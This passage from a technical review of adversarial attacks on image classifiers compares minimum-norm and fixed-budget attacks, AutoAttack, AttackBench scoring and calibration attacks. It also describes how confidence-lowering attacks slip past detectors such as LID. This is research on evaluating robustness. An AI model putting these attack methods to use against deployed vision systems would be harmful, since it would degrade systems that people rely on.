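| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
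| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Pang and colleagues' network, two fixed-budget attacks differ by 89 points because the gradient vanishes for the cross-entropy loss but not for the DLR loss. On Chan and colleagues' network, FAB misses most of the errors that both APGD runs find. Xiao and colleagues' network has discontinuous outputs, and FAB finds no adversarial errors there, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%. These gaps come from the loss and the gradients, and they don't match the division between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks.

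Bundling lowered the robust accuracy of a network that Wang and Zhang published in 2019 from 29.1%, under the strongest single attack, to 26.9%.

When a classifier has a random component, the wrong class's lead over the correct class itself affects robust accuracy. Croce and Hein normally leave FAB out of tests on such models because a small random variation can make an adversarial example on the decision boundary fail. On one such classifier where they did include it, robust accuracy was 63.1% under FAB and 11.7% under APGD with cross-entropy.

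### The dispute over maximum confidence

Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013) that attacks should aim for confident errors. They considered a program that flags a PDF file as malicious if its score is above a threshold. A malicious file that scores just below the threshold evades the program, but lowering the threshold slightly would catch it. They therefore let the attacker lower the score as far as possible within a maximum distance from the original file, which makes this a fixed-budget attack.

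Adjusting the threshold catches that file, but a minimum-norm attack can target the new threshold. As with confidence thresholds for rejecting inputs, this takes little extra distance on model A and much more on model B. The argument is therefore stronger for models whose margin rises slowly.

Biggio and colleagues also noted that maximising the score can lead the search into a region with no training data, where the score is unreliable, especially if the attacker is working on a substitute for the real classifier. They added a term that favours files resembling known legitimate ones, but said the attacker may then need to make more changes to reach the same score.

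In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that altered a label because they were studying what networks had learned. Someone attacking a real system would instead change the input as much as they could. They argue that minimal perturbations measure a model's sensitivity, while maximum-confidence attacks are better for testing its security.

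An experiment on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, supports testing with more than the smallest perturbations. One version of the system rejected images whose internal features were far from those of the training images. This helped only against small perturbations, so a test limited to the smallest ones would have missed the defence's failure against larger ones. Larger perturbations made an image's features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, although the image still looked nothing like that object.

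Their statistical argument is weaker. They write that minimally perturbed examples support guarantees only for an average level of perturbation, whereas a series of fixed-budget attacks shows how far accuracy falls at each level. This is true only if the tester reports just the average distance. The average boundary distance of the five images above is 0.33, but their individual distances also give the robust accuracy at every budget. Neither kind of attack can guarantee that accuracy won't fall further, because a better attack may find more errors.

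Biggio and Roli later co-wrote the paper that introduced FMN, a minimum-norm attack. In it, Pintor and colleagues describe minimum-norm attacks as better suited to evaluating robustness, because one run gives the accuracy at any budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget. Measured accuracy can then rise with the budget if the attack breaks an image at 0.3 but misses it at 0.5. The perturbation found at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.5, so the tester should count the image as broken at both budgets.

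The saving matters less for someone who needs the accuracy at only one budget. A fixed-budget attack can stop on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep shrinking a perturbation that is already within the budget. FMN combines the two goals by taking fixed-budget steps within its search for the smallest perturbation.

If every error counts equally, a test should use whichever kind of attack finds more errors in the available computing time. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, or the examples have to fool a model the attacker can't inspect, the size of the wrong class's lead over the other classes matters, so the test needs either a fixed-budget attack that maximises confidence or a minimum-norm attack with a required lead, such as CW with κ above zero.

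### AutoAttack and its mixed examples

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences that needs no tuning. It contains both kinds of attack and runs them in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps without restarts.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
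4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that all the earlier ones failed to break, so it needs more computation on a more robust model. *Adversarial Frontiers* measured this computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one. Under the l2 norm, AutoAttack needed an average of 195 queries per image on a network with no robustness and 7,566 on the most robust one.

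AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The order of the attacks doesn't affect this result, but it largely determines which adversarial examples the user gets. The following shares come from Croce and Hein's accuracies for the individual attacks.

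| CIFAR-10 network | Images broken by the first attack | Images broken only by later attacks | First attack's share of saved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 42.4% | 0.7% | 98% |
| MMA training | 34.2% | 8.7% | 80% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 1.6% | 39.5% | 4% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 4.0% | 89.5% | 4% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, almost all the saved examples come from an attack that keeps lowering the true class's probability after the label has changed. On Pang and colleagues' network, nearly all come from the DLR loss, which gives little reward for confidence. A difference in confidence between the two sets would therefore be partly due to the attacks. All four sets contain almost none of FAB's boundary examples, because FAB and Square Attack together add at most 1% of the test images after the two APGD runs. This is true even for Pang and colleagues'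 network, on which FAB alone breaks every image.

AutoAttack runs its later attacks only on images that the earlier ones failed on, so which attack made an example depends partly on how hard the image was to attack. Researchers should not treat saved AutoAttack examples as a neutral sample of adversarial examples, for instance when testing a detector. To get a neutral sample, they can run each attack separately on every image and record which attack made each example.

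### Scoring attacks by distance

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest budget that worked, so that every attack returned a distance. They used the smallest distance any attack found for each image as the best available estimate of r.

The score, called optimality, compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against budget:

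optimality = (ρ · ε_0 - area for this attack) / (ρ · ε_0 - area for the best distances)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy and ε_0 is the budget at which, going by the best distances, no image is still classified correctly. For the five images above, ε_0 is 0.6 and the best area is 0.33. An attack whose distances were all 10% larger than the best would have an area of 0.351 and an optimality of 92%, whatever the confidence of its adversarial examples.

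Fixed-budget attacks did very well on this minimum-norm task. On CIFAR-10 in l-infinity, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and ordinary APGD 97.5%, while PDPGD, the best attack designed for minimum distance, scored 90.8%. In l2, APGD and the minimum-norm attack DDN tied at 92.9%. CW scored 62.5% in l-infinity, among the five weakest attacks, though it is poorly suited to the limit of 2,000 queries.

Scores differed far more between implementations of the same attack than between these two families. On CIFAR-10 in l1, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% with the version in the ART library. The ART version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in l2, the AdvLib version, which uses the DLR loss by default, scored 95.9%, while the original, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2%.

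*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a July 2025 review, lists three recurring flaws in attack comparisons: unvalidated code, unequal computing budgets, and inconsistent models and measures, such as a success rate in one paper and a median distance in another. Cinà and colleagues warn in the review that a certificate of robustness could be invalid if the test behind it used a weak attack, a practical concern now that the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

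### Minimum-norm ensembles against AutoAttack

The newest large comparison, *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), covers 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. It uses 17 of them to build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks and keeps 13 for testing. Its algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds queries to whichever attack gains the most optimality per extra query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

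The pool of attacks includes APGD_min, a new version of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. The pool contains neither CW nor FAB. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The last column, calculated from the published allocations, gives the share of queries that went to APGD_min.

| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget | Average difference in robust accuracy at the usual budget | Queries for APGD_min |
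|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower (stronger) | 75% |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower (stronger) | 24% |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher (weaker) | 63% |

The ensembles' advantage is clearest over whole curves, which they were optimised for. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so its curve comes from runs at ten budgets, joined by straight lines. At the l-infinity budget most papers use to report robustness, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger on most models.

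The study is good evidence that minimum-norm attacks can match or beat AutoAttack, but it provides little evidence about CW or FAB. In l1 and l-infinity, most of the queries went to a converted fixed-budget attack. The pool also has no gradient-free attack, so the ensembles could overestimate the robustness of a network like Xiao and colleagues', on which Square Attack was by far the strongest attack.

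Whole curves also show how much a ranking depends on the chosen budget. Under AutoAttack in l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking across the range of budgets. In l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of the budgets were far from those the models were trained for, so a large shift may not matter to someone interested in a particular budget.

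One of the 17 models used to build the ensembles came from Stutz and colleagues' training with fading labels. AutoAttack and the ensembles all reduced its robust accuracy to 0.0% at the usual budget in all three norms. Over the whole curve, however, AutoAttack's optimality in l1 was 93.6%, its lowest on any of the 30 models, compared with 99.2% for the 12,000-query ensemble. AutoAttack found errors at the usual budget but was less good at finding the much smaller perturbations that were enough to cause them.

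Those perturbations were very small. In l2, the area under this model's curve was about a fortieth of that for Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. This is to be expected when training leaves the classes almost tied on attacked images. But these tests counted every error, including those that Stutz and colleagues' rejection rule would catch. With that rule, the rate of accepted errors on CIFAR-10 was only 52.2%, even at four times the l2 budget. The 0.0% is correct for the classifier without its rejection rule, but it greatly understates how well the full system works.

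### Attacks on confidence itself

Some attacks change a model's confidence but not its predicted label, so robust accuracy doesn't measure their effect. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adapts PGD and Square Attack for this purpose. Its algorithm accepts a change to the image only if the confidence moves in the desired direction and the predicted label stays the same.

The expected calibration error measures the damage. It sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The table shows the effect of the Square Attack version on a ResNet-50 network for CIFAR-100. The network's accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

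| Effect on the image | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Raise confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Move confidence to a random value | 0.514 | 0.558 |
| Lower it for right answers, raise it for wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |

Raising confidence did little damage because the network was already confident and usually right. The combined attack in the last row is also the most harmful in theory. If it raised confidence to 1 on every wrong answer and spread the probability evenly over all K classes on every right answer, the calibration error would be 1 - q/K, where q is the accuracy, which comes to 0.99 for this network.

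Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 0.99 to the limited number of steps. The loss they used probably contributes too. It lowers confidence by reducing the gap between the top two classes, and the search stops once that gap is below 0.01. A tie between two classes is therefore enough to stop the search, even if the other 98 have almost no probability. If every correct prediction ended at a confidence of 0.5, the calibration error would be 0.56, close to the measured value. These images end up almost where FAB's do, but on the correct side of the decision boundary.

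Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For images with a confidence near 0.9, the ResNet attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it to about 0.99. The logit scale explains much of this difference. With two classes, the gap between the logits shrinks by 0.8 when confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8, but grows by 2.4 when it rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

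Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples often miss those made to lower confidence. On CIFAR-100, the AUC of the LID detector fell from 0.90 for ordinary Square Attack examples to 0.54 for the version that lowers confidence. The drop was smaller in other cases, such as traffic signs attacked with PGD, where LID's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.89.

Obadinma and colleagues' most effective defence overall raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that the model is usually right. This repairs the average calibration of an accurate model under attack, but makes it harder to recognise when the model is genuinely uncertain.

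For a system that rejects uncertain inputs, a drop in confidence can be a failure even when the label is right. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, an attacker can make model A, the standard model, reject a correctly classified image with a perturbation of 0.165, slightly less than the 0.2 needed for an error. Model B, the robust model, needs 0.4 for an error but only 0.123 for a rejection. It is harder than model A to push into an error but easier to push into rejecting a correct answer, because its clean confidence of 0.881 is close to the threshold.
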